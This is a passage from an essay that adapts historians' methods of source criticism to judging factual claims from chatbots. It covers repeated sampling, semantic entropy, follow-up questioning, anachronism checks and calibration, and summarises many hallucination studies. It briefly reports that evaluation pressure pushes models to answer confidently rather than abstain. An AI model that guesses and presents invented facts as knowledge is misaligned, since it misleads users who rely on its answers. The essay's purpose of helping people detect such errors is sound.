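The fact-checkers did what Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. They left the College's page after 32 seconds on average, opened new tabs and looked up what other people had written about the organisation. Eight of the ten historians left that page too, after 88 seconds on average, but most never looked into the organisation behind it. Seven commented on the article's references, and several trusted the article more because of them, although two of the ten references were Yahoo news blogs and one was an online dictionary. In the lawsuit task, one historian spent nearly three of the five minutes reading the original court filing, as a historian writing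 about the case would, but the filing didn't name the man who paid.

The time limits probably hurt the historians, and Wineburg and McGrew think everyone would have done better with an hour. Two of the historians worked much as the fact-checkers did. The results show that an expert reader can study a page closely and learn very little about whether to trust it, but for these reasons they don't show that historical method fails online.

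A chatbot's answer gives such a reader even less to work with. It may include journal names and page numbers, but a model can invent those too. Checking other sources is also harder, because there may be none for an obscure fact. But the reader can still find out how often this model is right about this kind of question.

### Warnings that still apply to a language model

Langlois and Seignobos deny that any outward feature of a text can show it to be true. They call "the accent of sincerity" an illusion, because a practised liar can sound more convinced than an honest person who has doubts. They also reject the argument that a story is too vivid to have been made up, because real details are easy to move from one person, country or time to another. An associated error works in a similar way. In the example of Marta Ellingsrud, the invented botanist, the model wrongly gives Bergen, a place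 from her career, as her birthplace.

They also warn about blank forms. An official who has to fill in a detail he cares little about may infer it or make it up, and the result will look like any other completed form. Even an ordinary question shows what kind of answer is expected. A model asked "In which month did Ellingsrud die?" can supply a month whether or not it has learned anything about her death. Small models produced references for Smith and colleagues that listed the same book under several different years, and these look very much like forms that someone filled in without the information.

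The rule about single statements matters even more with models. Langlois and Seignobos observe that even a false story needs a framework of true facts around it. In a model's answer, the framework is usually the part that many texts repeat, so it is the easiest part to check and the most likely to be right. ChatGPT placed Adam Kalai's doctorate at the right university but got the dissertation's title and year wrong. A user who confirmed the university would have learned little about whether the title was correct.

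Removing the mistakes from an account doesn't make the rest reliable. Some eighteenth-century scholars cut the miracles out of biblical stories and treated the rest as history. Langlois and Seignobos compare this to removing Puss in Boots from the fairy tale and keeping his master, the Marquis of Carabas, as a historical figure. If a biography written by a language model includes an impossible date, correcting the date doesn't make the other claims any less doubtful.

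### Questions that need new wording

Other questions assume a person who saw or heard something. They can still be useful if we ask them about the training text instead:

| A historian asks about a witness | A user can ask about a model |
|---|---|
| Was the author placed to observe this? | Did enough texts state this for the model to learn it? |
| When did the author write it down? | Did anyone publish it before the training data ended? |
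| Is the fact so large that nobody could miss it? | Do many texts repeat it? |
| Did prejudice affect what the author saw? | Does the subject have a strong association with some other answer? |
| Did the interviewer suggest the answer? | Does the question suggest it? |

The "null and void" rule also applies to language models. A closed-book answer about an event's arbitrary details is worthless as evidence if the event happened after the training data ended, or if the only record of it is in a ledger that nobody has digitised, though the answer could still be a lucky guess. Such clear cases are uncommon because users rarely know what a model trained on and usually have to estimate it from how much people have written about the subject.

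Langlois and Seignobos give more weight to a statement that its author would have found improbable, since he would hardly have made it unless he had seen the thing. The comparable case for a model may be an answer that goes against the obvious association. When the question is where Ellingsrud was born, "Bodø" would be slightly better evidence of recall than "Bergen", because her name alone would lead a model to Bergen. But this is weak evidence at best, because the program sometimes picks unlikely words by chance.

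### Where the comparison with a witness fails

A historian can ask what Pitcairn could see from where he stood, but a model has no such position. Most external criticism of a model's answer is easy, because the user knows which program produced it and when, and has an exact copy of the text. But it is nearly useless, because it doesn't show where a particular claim came from, which is the one thing the user needs to know.

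The historians in Wineburg's experiment connected every detail to its source, so one of them could reject a description he had remembered once he saw that it came from a novel. A language model learns from the novel, the sworn statements and the textbook together. If it later describes the colonists' formation, its answer may not show which of them it drew on.

A model's memory is in some ways more like oral tradition than an archive. Langlois and Seignobos trust writing more than speech because a written statement stays fixed, while a story may change with each retelling. A model trains on written text but keeps weights rather than the text, so details can shift or merge. But a person repeating a rumour has at least heard something, whereas the model had received no information about Ellingsrud's assistant when it said he came from Oslo.

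Questions about motive don't work on a model's claims, and they could mislead a careful reader. Historians tend to trust facts that an author mentions in passing and has no stake in, because he had no reason to lie about them. A botanist's birthplace is such a fact, but a model can easily make it up. A model also can't make a statement against its own interest, as Stiles did against his side's. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' tests push models to answer rather than abstain. Even if we call that a motive, it applies to every question the model might not know the answer to, so it doesn't help the user decide which answers to doubt.

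### Do historians agree on what counts as proof?

One objection to borrowing these methods is that historians have no settled standard themselves, so it seems odd to offer one to chatbot users. Historians share broad principles, but they have never agreed on how much evidence it takes to establish a fact, and Langlois and Seignobos complain that their own colleagues ignore the rule about single witnesses.

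Wineburg's historians included a medievalist and a specialist in Japan, who approached the Lexington texts in much the same way as the Americanists. They all asked similar questions, though they might have disagreed about how much the answers proved. Langlois and Seignobos thought that criticism "can prove no fact" and only yields probabilities.

Users of language models don't have to settle the matter by agreement. *Evidence Explained* tells researchers not to score information numerically and add up the results. That is sensible advice about Pitcairn, since nobody can find out how often a man in his position was right. But an evaluator can ask a model a thousand questions with known answers and count how often each warning sign accompanies a false answer. A user can also ask the model the same question again in a fresh conversation, which no historian can do with Pitcairn.

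## Does getting the same answer repeatedly show that the model knows it?

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, which was enough to show that it didn't reliably know the answer. Repeated sampling applies the same idea by asking a question several times. A fact the model has learned well should come out nearly every time, while guesses should vary.

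Three matching dates would also have been some evidence that the model knew the birthday, but how much depends on how the model answers when it doesn't know. A model that picked evenly among 365 dates would give the same date three times in a row in about one of every 133,000 sets of three answers. But models don't guess evenly. If a model answered "1 January" 80 percent of the time when it had not learned a birthday, it would give that answer three times in a row about half the time.

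### Why repetition tells more about a model than about a witness

Historians don't trust a witness's story more because he repeats it. Major Pitcairn said until he died that the colonists fired the first shot at Lexington, but his last account was no better as evidence than his first, because he remembered what he had said before and had reasons to stick to it.

A model in a new conversation normally has no record of its earlier answers, so they don't influence the new one. Each answer is sampled independently from the same probabilities, and ten answers give a rough estimate of those probabilities.

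Ten matching answers from a model all come from the same weights, so whatever produced a wrong answer once can produce it every time. They therefore don't count as ten separate sources. Repetition shows how likely a model is to give an answer, but not whether it learned that answer from a text about the subject.

### Turning repeated answers into a score

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied the idea to whole passages. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and then generated 20 more versions of each from the same prompt. They asked ChatGPT whether each new version supported each sentence of the original, counting a yes as 0 and a no as 1. The average was the sentence's suspicion score, so a sentence that 18 of the 20 versions supported would score 0.1.

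Human annotators found errors in 73 percent of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers evaluated the scores by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector finds most of its targets with few false alarms. For finding false sentences, the scores reached 93.4 out of 100, compared with 73.0 for chance and at most 87.5 for GPT-3's own token probabilities. For finding accurate sentences, they reached 67.1, compared with 27.0 for chance, so a fair number of false sentences still looked accurate. Manakul and colleagues chose subjects with long Wikipedia articles to avoid very obscure ones, so the results may not apply to the facts that are hardest to check.

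Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues describe in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measures how widely the answers to a single question spread. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do.
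3. Work out the share of answers in each group, p, and compute H = −Σ p ln p, where Σ means adding up over the groups and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times where Marta Ellingsrud, an invented botanist, was born. If five answers are Bergen, three are Oslo and two are Bodø, the three groups contribute 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32 to the entropy, for a total of 1.03.

| Ten answers | H |
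|---|---:|
| 10 Bergen | 0 |
| 9 Bergen, 1 Oslo | 0.33 |
| 5 Bergen, 3 Oslo, 2 Bodø | 1.03 |
| 10 different towns | 2.30 |

The score doesn't show which answer is right. Ellingsrud came from Bodø, but the model gave that answer only twice in the third row and never in the first, where the entropy is lowest. In a real example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

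The full method weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. A simpler version just counts answers, as in the table, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it worked about as well. Users can do this counting themselves without seeing any probabilities.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that treated every wording as a different answer. Farquhar and colleagues also tested 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else written about them online. Semantic entropy separated true from false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

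### When the wrong answer comes back every time

An AUROC of 0.79 still allows for many false claims that a model repeats consistently. A model with no information about when Ellingsrud died might give six different months in ten attempts. But it can repeat other errors every time, whether they are associated, such as giving Bergen as her birthplace, or unassociated, such as placing her assistant, Olav Tveitmoen, in Oslo.

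In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested detectors separately on stable and scattered errors. They took wrong answers to science and trivia questions, sampled 15 more answers to each question, and counted an error as stable if every answer meant the same thing. Across four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on scattered errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on stable ones. It often did worse than chance on stable errors because they hardly vary, whereas right answers sometimes vary a little.

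A test that looks for variation between answers was bound to miss errors chosen because they vary little. The effect of model size is less obvious. Tan and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer scattered errors than smaller ones, but about as many stable errors, or even slightly more.

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions several times. The small model gets 400 right, gives wrong answers that vary on 500, and repeats the same wrong answer on 100. The larger model's counts are 700, 200 and 100. If both models always repeat their right answers, 80 percent of the small model's consistent answers are right, compared with 88 percent of the larger model's. A consistent answer from the larger model therefore deserves more trust, even though repeating the questions reveals only two thirds of its errors, compared with five sixths of the small model's.

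*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that stayed the same every time were false. On the test set in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.595, and SelfCheckGPT-style comparisons reached 0.579. Both papers propose rival detectors, so they may not show the older methods at their best. Still, we would expect scores this far below 0.79 on questions that produce many stable errors.

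### Where stable errors come from

One reason a model repeats an answer is that it strongly associates the answer with terms in the question. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 and other models short factual questions ten times each and took the most common answer. They also measured how often the names and terms in the question and the answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. More of the ten answers agreed when those terms appeared together more often. Some of that agreement must be real recall, since models learn well-connected facts more easily, but they report the same pattern for wrong answers.

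One of their questions was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model's answer was the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Wikipedia articles connect "computer scientist" with the ACM far more often than with the academy, so the wrong answer was more strongly associated with the term.

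Wang and colleagues also trained small models on profiles of invented people whose surnames hinted at other details, as a Russian surname suggests a Russian birthplace. They then asked the models about people who weren't in the training data. When the surname determined the detail 90 percent of the time, most detectors that looked for signs of uncertainty worked poorly, because the models had learned a real pattern and applied it to new people. A model might place Tveitmoen in Oslo every time for the same reason.

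Post-training seems to make the problem worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their chatbot versions on 22,267 trivia questions, counting the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95 percent. The paper gives conflicting counts (1,366 such errors for one Mistral chatbot in one place and 1,630 in another), but by either count the chatbots made at least ten times as many as the base models.

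When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to these questions, about 68 percent of the Mistral chatbot's errors persisted, and the right answer appeared in only about 7 percent of the samples. The model's median rank for the first token of the right answer was 6th on general trivia but 42nd on a question set with many little-known subjects. Asking again is therefore unlikely to produce the right answer when the fact is obscure.

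Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.51 for semantic entropy on chatbots, against 0.78 on base models. The low chatbot score probably reflects their focus on high-confidence errors, since semantic entropy averaged 0.79 on the models that Farquhar and colleagues tested, which were also chatbots.

### Errors sorted by certainty and by knowledge

A model can consistently give a wrong answer even about a fact it has learned. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorted errors by whether the model knew the right answer and how certain it was of the wrong one. As in the group's earlier work, a model counted as knowing an answer if it gave that answer six times out of six. The researchers then reworded the prompts to see which of these answers the models would stop giving.

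| | The model knows the right answer | The model doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| **High certainty** | The same wrong answer keeps coming back under this prompt, but another prompt may bring out the right one | The same wrong answer keeps coming back, and rewording is unlikely to bring out the right one |
| **Low certainty** | Answers scatter, and the right one may be among them | Answers scatter, and the right one is probably not among them |

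With the new prompts, the models wrongly answered between 4 and 14 percent of the questions they had answered correctly six times. Some of these prompts were ordinary requests for help or for accurate answers. The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by its lead over the next most likely token, and by semantic entropy. Between 9 and 43 percent of the errors the models made despite knowing the answer were high-certainty, depending on the model, questions and measure. Those figures leave out errors made from ignorance, which are the main danger with obscure facts.

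To check whether the models knew the lost answers, Simhi and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers. This recovered 13 to 21 percent of the answers the models had known, but produced the right answer to only 5 to 7 percent of the questions they had never answered correctly.

High-certainty errors were more likely than other errors to recur under a different prompt, but most still did not. When the researchers used semantic entropy to identify them, two prompts shared an average of 13 to 27 percent of their high-certainty errors on one question set. In the other cases, changing the prompt produced a right answer or a less certain wrong one. Rewording a prompt can therefore expose some errors that repeating it word for word would miss, as long as the model has learned the fact.

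### When a known fact looks like a guess

A model can also give varied answers about a fact it knows. Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. These answers agree, but the method grouped them separately because "1998" doesn't imply the exact date, and it wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. If ten answers split evenly in this way, the entropy would be 0.69, about twice the score for nine answers of Bergen and one of Oslo.

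Whoever groups the answers has to decide how much detail matters. Someone who needs only the year should group both BSkyB answers together, but if the day matters, they should ask for it and check whether it stays the same. The question may also be unclear. "When did Ellingsrud start at Bergen?" could refer to her studies or her first job, and a model that knew both dates might alternate between them.

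Long answers may differ only because they include different details. One biography of a botanist may cover her family and another her fieldwork, with no contradiction between them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies into single claims and asked about each one, rather than comparing whole paragraphs.

When a model knows a fact, it usually gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. In tests by Simhi and colleagues, of the questions that models answered correctly at least once in six attempts, they answered 86 to 95 percent correctly all six times. Conflicting answers are therefore a good reason for doubt.

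### How to repeat a question

Each attempt needs a new conversation, with memory features and web search turned off. In the same conversation, the earlier answer becomes part of the text the model continues, so the next answer may copy it. With search on, ten answers may all repeat one web page.

Claims from a long answer need separate questions too. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that semantic entropy in long answers from small Qwen models was 28 to 34 percent lower on inventions that directly followed another invention than on the first invention in the run. This is probably because later inventions only have to fit the earlier ones. Once a model has written that Tveitmoen grew up in Oslo, an Oslo school is an easy guess. A user can check the claim about the school by asking about it without pasting in the biography.

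Repeated questions should vary in wording but keep the same meaning. "Where was Marta Ellingsrud born?" can be reworded as "What was Marta Ellingsrud's birthplace?", but "Was Ellingsrud born in Bergen?" suggests an answer. Asking different questions about the same claim is a separate test that can catch other errors.

Repeated answers are evidence of knowledge only if the sampling temperature is above zero. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, so the answers would be identical whether or not the model knew the fact. A low temperature above zero can also make an uncertain model answer consistently. Suppose a model gives Bergen a probability of 60 percent and Oslo 40 percent. At a temperature of 1, it would answer Bergen ten times in a row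 less than 1 percent of the time. At 0.2, Bergen's probability rises to 88 percent, and ten in a row would occur 29 percent of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1, a sensible choice for anyone who can set it. Most chat apps don't show the setting, so their users should give less weight to agreement among repeated answers. A higher temperature doesn't reliably produce the right answer. When Huang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1, the share of the Mistral chatbot's errors that persisted fell from 68 to 44 percent, but the right answer still appeared in only 12 percent of samples.

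Sampling five to ten answers is usually enough. Manakul and colleagues found that using 20 samples instead of 4 raised the correlation between their scores and human judgments only from 0.76 to 0.78. Farquhar and colleagues settled on ten for single questions. If a model gives a different answer 20 percent of the time, that answer will be absent from three samples about half the time and from ten samples 11 percent of the time. An answer the model gives 5 percent of the time will be absent from ten samples 60 percent of the time, but an answer that rare seldom changes the conclusion.

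### What to conclude from the answers

Suppose that ten answers all match for 90 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. The 90 percent is close to what Simhi and colleagues found with six attempts, but the 30 percent is an assumption, and the real rate would vary with the model and the question. A full match then has a likelihood ratio of 3. For the most viewed subjects in the study by Cheang and colleagues, it would raise the chance that a claim is true from a base rate of 52 percent to about 76 percent, but for the least viewed, it would raise it from 5 percent to only 14 percent.

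Answers would disagree for 10 percent of true claims and 70 percent of false ones, a likelihood ratio of one seventh. Disagreement would lower the chance that a claim is true from 52 percent to about 13 percent, or from 5 percent to less than 1 percent. With these figures, scattered answers are a stronger reason to reject a claim than matching answers are to accept it. A user who gets ten matching answers about an obscure person still needs other evidence.

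## Can follow-up questions expose an invented claim?

Asking about facts related to the claim may provide further evidence. Texts that mention a real paper usually give several details together, such as its title, authors, journal and year, so a model that learned the title from them has often learned the authors too. If the model made up the title, it has to make up the authors as well, and it may name different people each time it is asked.

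The most useful follow-up questions are about something that nearly always appears alongside the claim, as a paper's authors do with its title. The obituaries of Marta Ellingsrud, the invented botanist, mention where she worked but not where she was born, so a model may be right about her workplace even if it can't give her birthplace.

### Asking who wrote a paper that may not exist

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on computer science references in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They asked six models, including GPT-4, for five titles on each of 200 topics, or 1,000 titles per model. They searched Bing for each exact title and counted it as invented if nothing came up. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. GPT-4 invented 47 percent of its titles, and the other models invented 60 to 77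 percent.

The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. For the direct question, they asked ten times in each of three wordings whether the paper existed, and the score was the share of yes answers. For the indirect question, they asked in three separate sessions who wrote the paper, had the model rate how far the lists of authors overlapped, from 0 to 100 percent, and averaged the ratings.

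One title was "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". The model answered yes when asked whether the paper existed. When asked who wrote it, the model named Mark Braverman and three others in one answer, Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in another, and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in a third. No name appears in more than one answer, which suggests that the title is invented. Rao and Yehudayoff did write a book called *Communication Complexity and Applications*, and the model probably built the title from it.

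On GPT-4, the indirect question had an AUROC of 0.88 and the best direct question 0.89, so neither was clearly better. The indirect question did better on ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two kinds of question worked best on every model. Neither kind worked well on the smallest Llama model.

The indirect question fails when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 made up "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors all three times. They wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*, so the error comes from an association with a real book and stays the same across sessions. The test can also reject a real paper if the model learned the title but not the authors.

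A reference may also be only partly invented. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identified 30 fabricated references in 14 computing education papers, including one with a real title and the correct venue but entirely wrong authors. Asking a model whether this paper exists could get a truthful "yes". Even a fully correct reference may not support the claim attached to it. In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 answered research questions with citations but without web search. The reference was wrong for 28 percent of its claims, but the cited source did not support the content of 74 percent. A user who needs a particular finding should therefore ask what the paper found as well as who wrote it.

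### Cross-examination and chain-of-verification

Two other groups automated the questioning in 2023. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) used a method modeled on courtroom cross-examination. One model makes a claim, and a second model, the examiner, asks questions about it. The examiner asks follow-up questions based on the answers for up to five rounds, then judges the claim correct or incorrect. In one case, the first model claimed that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the first model answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

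The researchers often used the same model for both roles. With ChatGPT in both and a majority verdict from three examinations, the method caught 84 percent of the false claims on a question set with many little-known subjects. Of the claims it rejected, 87 percent were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 36 percent of the false claims.

Cohen and colleagues also read 96 of the examinations. In about 80 percent of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the first model had answered at least one of its questions wrongly. For example, a model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, and when the examiner asked how many it has, the model said eight again. (It has six.)

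Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues developed chain-of-verification, which needs only one model (*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, 2023). The model writes a draft, lists questions that would check it, answers them, and revises the draft. ChatGPT, for instance, included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York, but when asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago.

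The main tests used Llama 65B. When the researchers asked it to list people of a given profession who were born in a given city, only about 17 percent of the names were right. When they asked about each person separately, it answered about 70 percent of the questions correctly. Verification raised the share of right names to 36 percent at best. It cut the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also removed about a third of the right names, lowering their average from 0.59 to 0.38.

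*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version that asks the model one question about each key fact in a text. If a text lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006, one question asks for the years, and the model's reply of 1978, 1986 and 2022 exposes the error. The paper compares this method with the strongest version of SelfCheckGPT, which relies on repeated sampling. Across two small models and four sets of questions and biographies, the simpler method scored higher in three of the eight comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. Its main advantage is needing fewer calls to the model.

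### Why each question needs a new conversation

Follow-up questions work less well if the model's earlier answer is still in its context. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that models tended to repeat invented claims from that answer. When Llama 65B answered its verification questions with the draft in context, 29 percent of the names in its final lists were correct, compared with 36 percent when the draft was left out.

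*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports that after giving a wrong one-word answer, models invented details to support it. Asked whether any senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale. In a new session, it said that Hale had gone to Bowdoin. Across three sets of questions like this, GPT-4 recognised 87 percent of its false supporting claims as false when it saw them in a new session, and ChatGPT recognised 67 percent.

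Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then to choose again. The model changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when the second prompt hid its first choice, but only 13.1 percent when the prompt showed it. These averages include cases where the prompt also gave the opinion of another (fictitious) model. Without that opinion, Gemma never changed an answer that the prompt showed.

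The same models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. So a model's response to "Are you sure?" isn't good evidence about the fact. If the model sticks to its answer, it may only be repeating the answer already in the conversation, and if it backs down, it may be reacting to the challenge.

More recent models still carry errors forward. Fan and colleagues found that 3 to 20 percent of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. But a long conversation isn't harmful in itself. As conversations went on, the models made more errors in tasks that required citations but fewer in coding, probably because the coding questions became narrower.

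A follow-up question should include only what the model needs to identify the subject. Suppose a model has written that Marta Ellingsrud studied under Professor Blytt. Asking "Who supervised Marta Ellingsrud?" in a new conversation is a fair test. Asking "What did Ellingsrud's supervisor, Professor Blytt, work on?" gives the answer away.

### When a yes-or-no question helps

Open questions can miss what a model knows, because a model can often recognise an answer it can't produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on made-up facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they learned to state it. When they were then trained on other facts, they lost the ability to state the original fact before they lost the ability to confirm it.

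The researchers found a similar gap in GPT 5.4. It was right half the time when they asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When they proposed a score instead, it accepted 80 percent of the true ones and rejected 88 percent of the false ones. It was therefore about 6.7 times (80/12) as likely to accept a true score as a false one.

That ratio is probably too high for a claim the model made itself, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores, whereas a model already assigns a high probability to its own wrong answer. Models also had more trouble rejecting near misses. When asked which song held a given place in the American music charts, they were more likely to accept the song from the week before or after than another song from the top ten. After the researchers trained models on a changed fact, the models often confirmed both the old answer and the new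 one. Models never became able to both state and confirm lottery numbers reliably, which few texts repeat.

Dhuliawala and colleagues found that open questions worked slightly better than yes-or-no questions when the model answered each one separately. They also noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question proposed. It makes sense to start with an open question, and to try yes-or-no questions if the model can't answer it.

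A yes is more informative if the user also asks about decoys. The user could ask, in separate conversations, whether Ellingsrud was born in Bergen, in Bodø and in Tromsø. If the model says yes to all three, its yes to Bergen doesn't support the claim. If it says yes only to Bergen, that is some evidence for the claim, but a strong association between her name and the city could produce the same result.

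### How Lorenzo Valla exposed a forgery

All these methods compare a model's answers with one another. Historians also compare a document with what they know about its period. The best-known example is the Donation of Constantine, a document in which the Roman emperor Constantine supposedly gave Pope Sylvester I authority over Rome and the western empire in the early fourth century. Medieval popes used it to support claims to political power. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla argued that it was a fake, and historians now think it dates from around the eighth century.

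Valla had no earlier copy of the decree for comparison, so he looked for things in it that a fourth-century Roman could not have written. The decree mentions Constantine's "satraps", a title for Persian governors that Roman emperors didn't use for their own officials. It ranks Constantinople among the chief seats of the Church, although the city did not yet have that name at the supposed date. It describes the emperor's diadem as gold, but according to Valla it was cloth. He also pointed out that much of the Latin was too clumsy for Constantine's court.

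Valla had a motive, since his patron, Alfonso of Aragon, was in conflict with the pope. But readers could check his points without trusting him. They also didn't have to find out what Constantine had really given Sylvester, which would have been much harder than checking when Constantinople got its name.

### Testing a model's claim for anachronisms

Valla was testing whether the document was authentic, which is a question of external criticism. The same comparison can serve internal criticism, by showing that what a claim says could not have happened. Suppose Ellingsrud was born in 1910, and a model writes that the University of Bergen appointed her in 1938, that she had studied under the botanist Axel Blytt, and that her letter of appointment is file 1938/4417 in a local archive. Finding the letter might take a trip to Norway, but each part of the claim suggests a quicker check. (The university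 and Blytt are real, while the archive's numbering is invented.)

| Question | What the user finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Did the institution exist yet? | The university dates from 1946 | It could not have appointed anyone in 1938 |
| Could the person have been alive? | Blytt died in 1898 | He could not have taught someone born in 1910 |
| Does the file number fit the archive's scheme? | The archive numbers its files by year, and 1938 ends at 912 | No file has that number |

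The user should get these dates from a reference work rather than from the same model, and consider whether there is an innocent explanation. Bergen had a museum with its own botanists long before it had a university, and the museum later became part of the university. A careless obituary writer might use the later name, so Ellingsrud may really have started work in Bergen in 1938, but no similar explanation would make the claim about Blytt true.

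Passing these tests proves much less than failing them. A file number of 1938/417 would have fitted the scheme, but so would 911 others. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes fabricated citations whose parts each look correct but together match no real publication. The models combined real-sounding surnames from the right field into author lists that no paper has, and sometimes produced invalid DOIs in the correct format. A capable model has also been trained on a great deal of text about most periods, so it will probably make fewer mistakes like "satraps" than a medieval forger did.

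### Questions that liars don't expect

Agrawal and colleagues took the idea of indirect questions from advice on interviewing witnesses, which is to speak to them separately and ask open questions. For example, an interviewer should ask what the suspect was holding rather than whether he had a gun in his right hand.

The psychologist Aldert Vrij and colleagues tested a version of this in *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009). Some pairs of people had lunch together in a restaurant, and other pairs only pretended that they had. An interviewer questioned each person alone, starting with questions that liars would expect, then asking about things like the restaurant's layout and requesting a drawing of it. On the unexpected questions, the lying partners' answers matched each other less well than the truthful partners' did, but there was no such gap on the expected ones. Using the unexpected questions,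 the researchers could correctly classify up to 80 percent of the participants, and the drawings worked particularly well.

Follow-up questions are better at exposing a language model's invented claims when they have no obvious default answer. Two new conversations may both produce the answer that Ellingsrud's assistant went to school in Oslo, because many Norwegians did. They are less likely to produce the same title for his first article if the model has learned nothing about him. With human liars, the method works because they prepare a story but can't prepare for every question. A language model has no intent to deceive and has not rehearsed a story, so a question can't catch it unprepared in the same way.

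A wrong detail is also weaker evidence of invention when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person. People who really ate in the restaurant saw where the door was, even if nobody mentioned it. A model has only the information in its training texts, so it may have learned a true fact about Ellingsrud and still invent the layout of her laboratory.

### Why a contradiction counts for more than a consistent story

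If a claim implies something we know is false, the claim is false. For example, Blytt died before Ellingsrud was born, so he didn't teach her. But when a model's answers conflict with each other, we know only that at least one of them is wrong. If it names three different supervisors for Ellingsrud in three conversations, at least two of those answers are probably invented, but the claim that the university appointed her may still be true.

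Consistent answers to follow-up questions don't prove that a model recalled a claim, because an invented story can also be consistent. A model writes each sentence to fit the ones before it, so its later answers tend to agree with what it has already made up. Asking in a new conversation removes that influence, but the associations in the model's weights remain and can produce the same false answer again.

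Training can even make a model's inventions more consistent. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied six open models during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful attempts at a task. When a model reached the right answer, the training rewarded the whole attempt, including any false statements the model had generated while thinking. In later multiple-choice tests, the models picked these false statements 4.8 percentage points more often than before, compared with an increase of only 0.2 points for false statements about questions that were not part of the training. The increase was almost the same whether or not the model had corrected the false statement while thinking. The results suggest that an invention can become something the model reliably repeats, although picking an answer from a list isn't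 the same as producing it unprompted.

Suppose, for illustration, that the answers to follow-up questions are consistent for 90 percent of true claims and 60 percent of false ones. Consistent answers would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and inconsistent answers a ratio of 0.25. For a claim about a little-known person, with a base rate of 5 percent, consistent answers would raise the chance that the claim is true to only about 7 percent, and inconsistent answers would lower it to about 1 percent. With a base rate of 52 percent, the results would be about 62 and 21 percent.

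A user who has already asked the original question ten times shouldn't multiply the likelihood ratios from the repetition and follow-up tests. A strong association with Bergen could lead the model both to repeat the birthplace and to supply a matching school and family, so consistent follow-up answers would add little evidence beyond the repeated answers.

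## Can the model's own stated confidence be trusted?

Asking repeated and follow-up questions takes time, so a user may prefer to ask the model how sure it is. A reply such as "90 percent" helps only if the user knows how often the model is right when it gives that figure.

### How to calculate calibration error

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. To test this, an evaluator needs questions with known answers. Suppose a model answers 200 such questions about little-known botanists and gives a percentage with each answer. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into four groups of 50, called bins:

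| Average confidence | Right answers out of 50 | Share right | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 55% | 25 | 50% | 5 points |
| 70% | 30 | 60% | 10 points |
| 84% | 32 | 64% | 20 points |
| 95% | 35 | 70% | 25 points |

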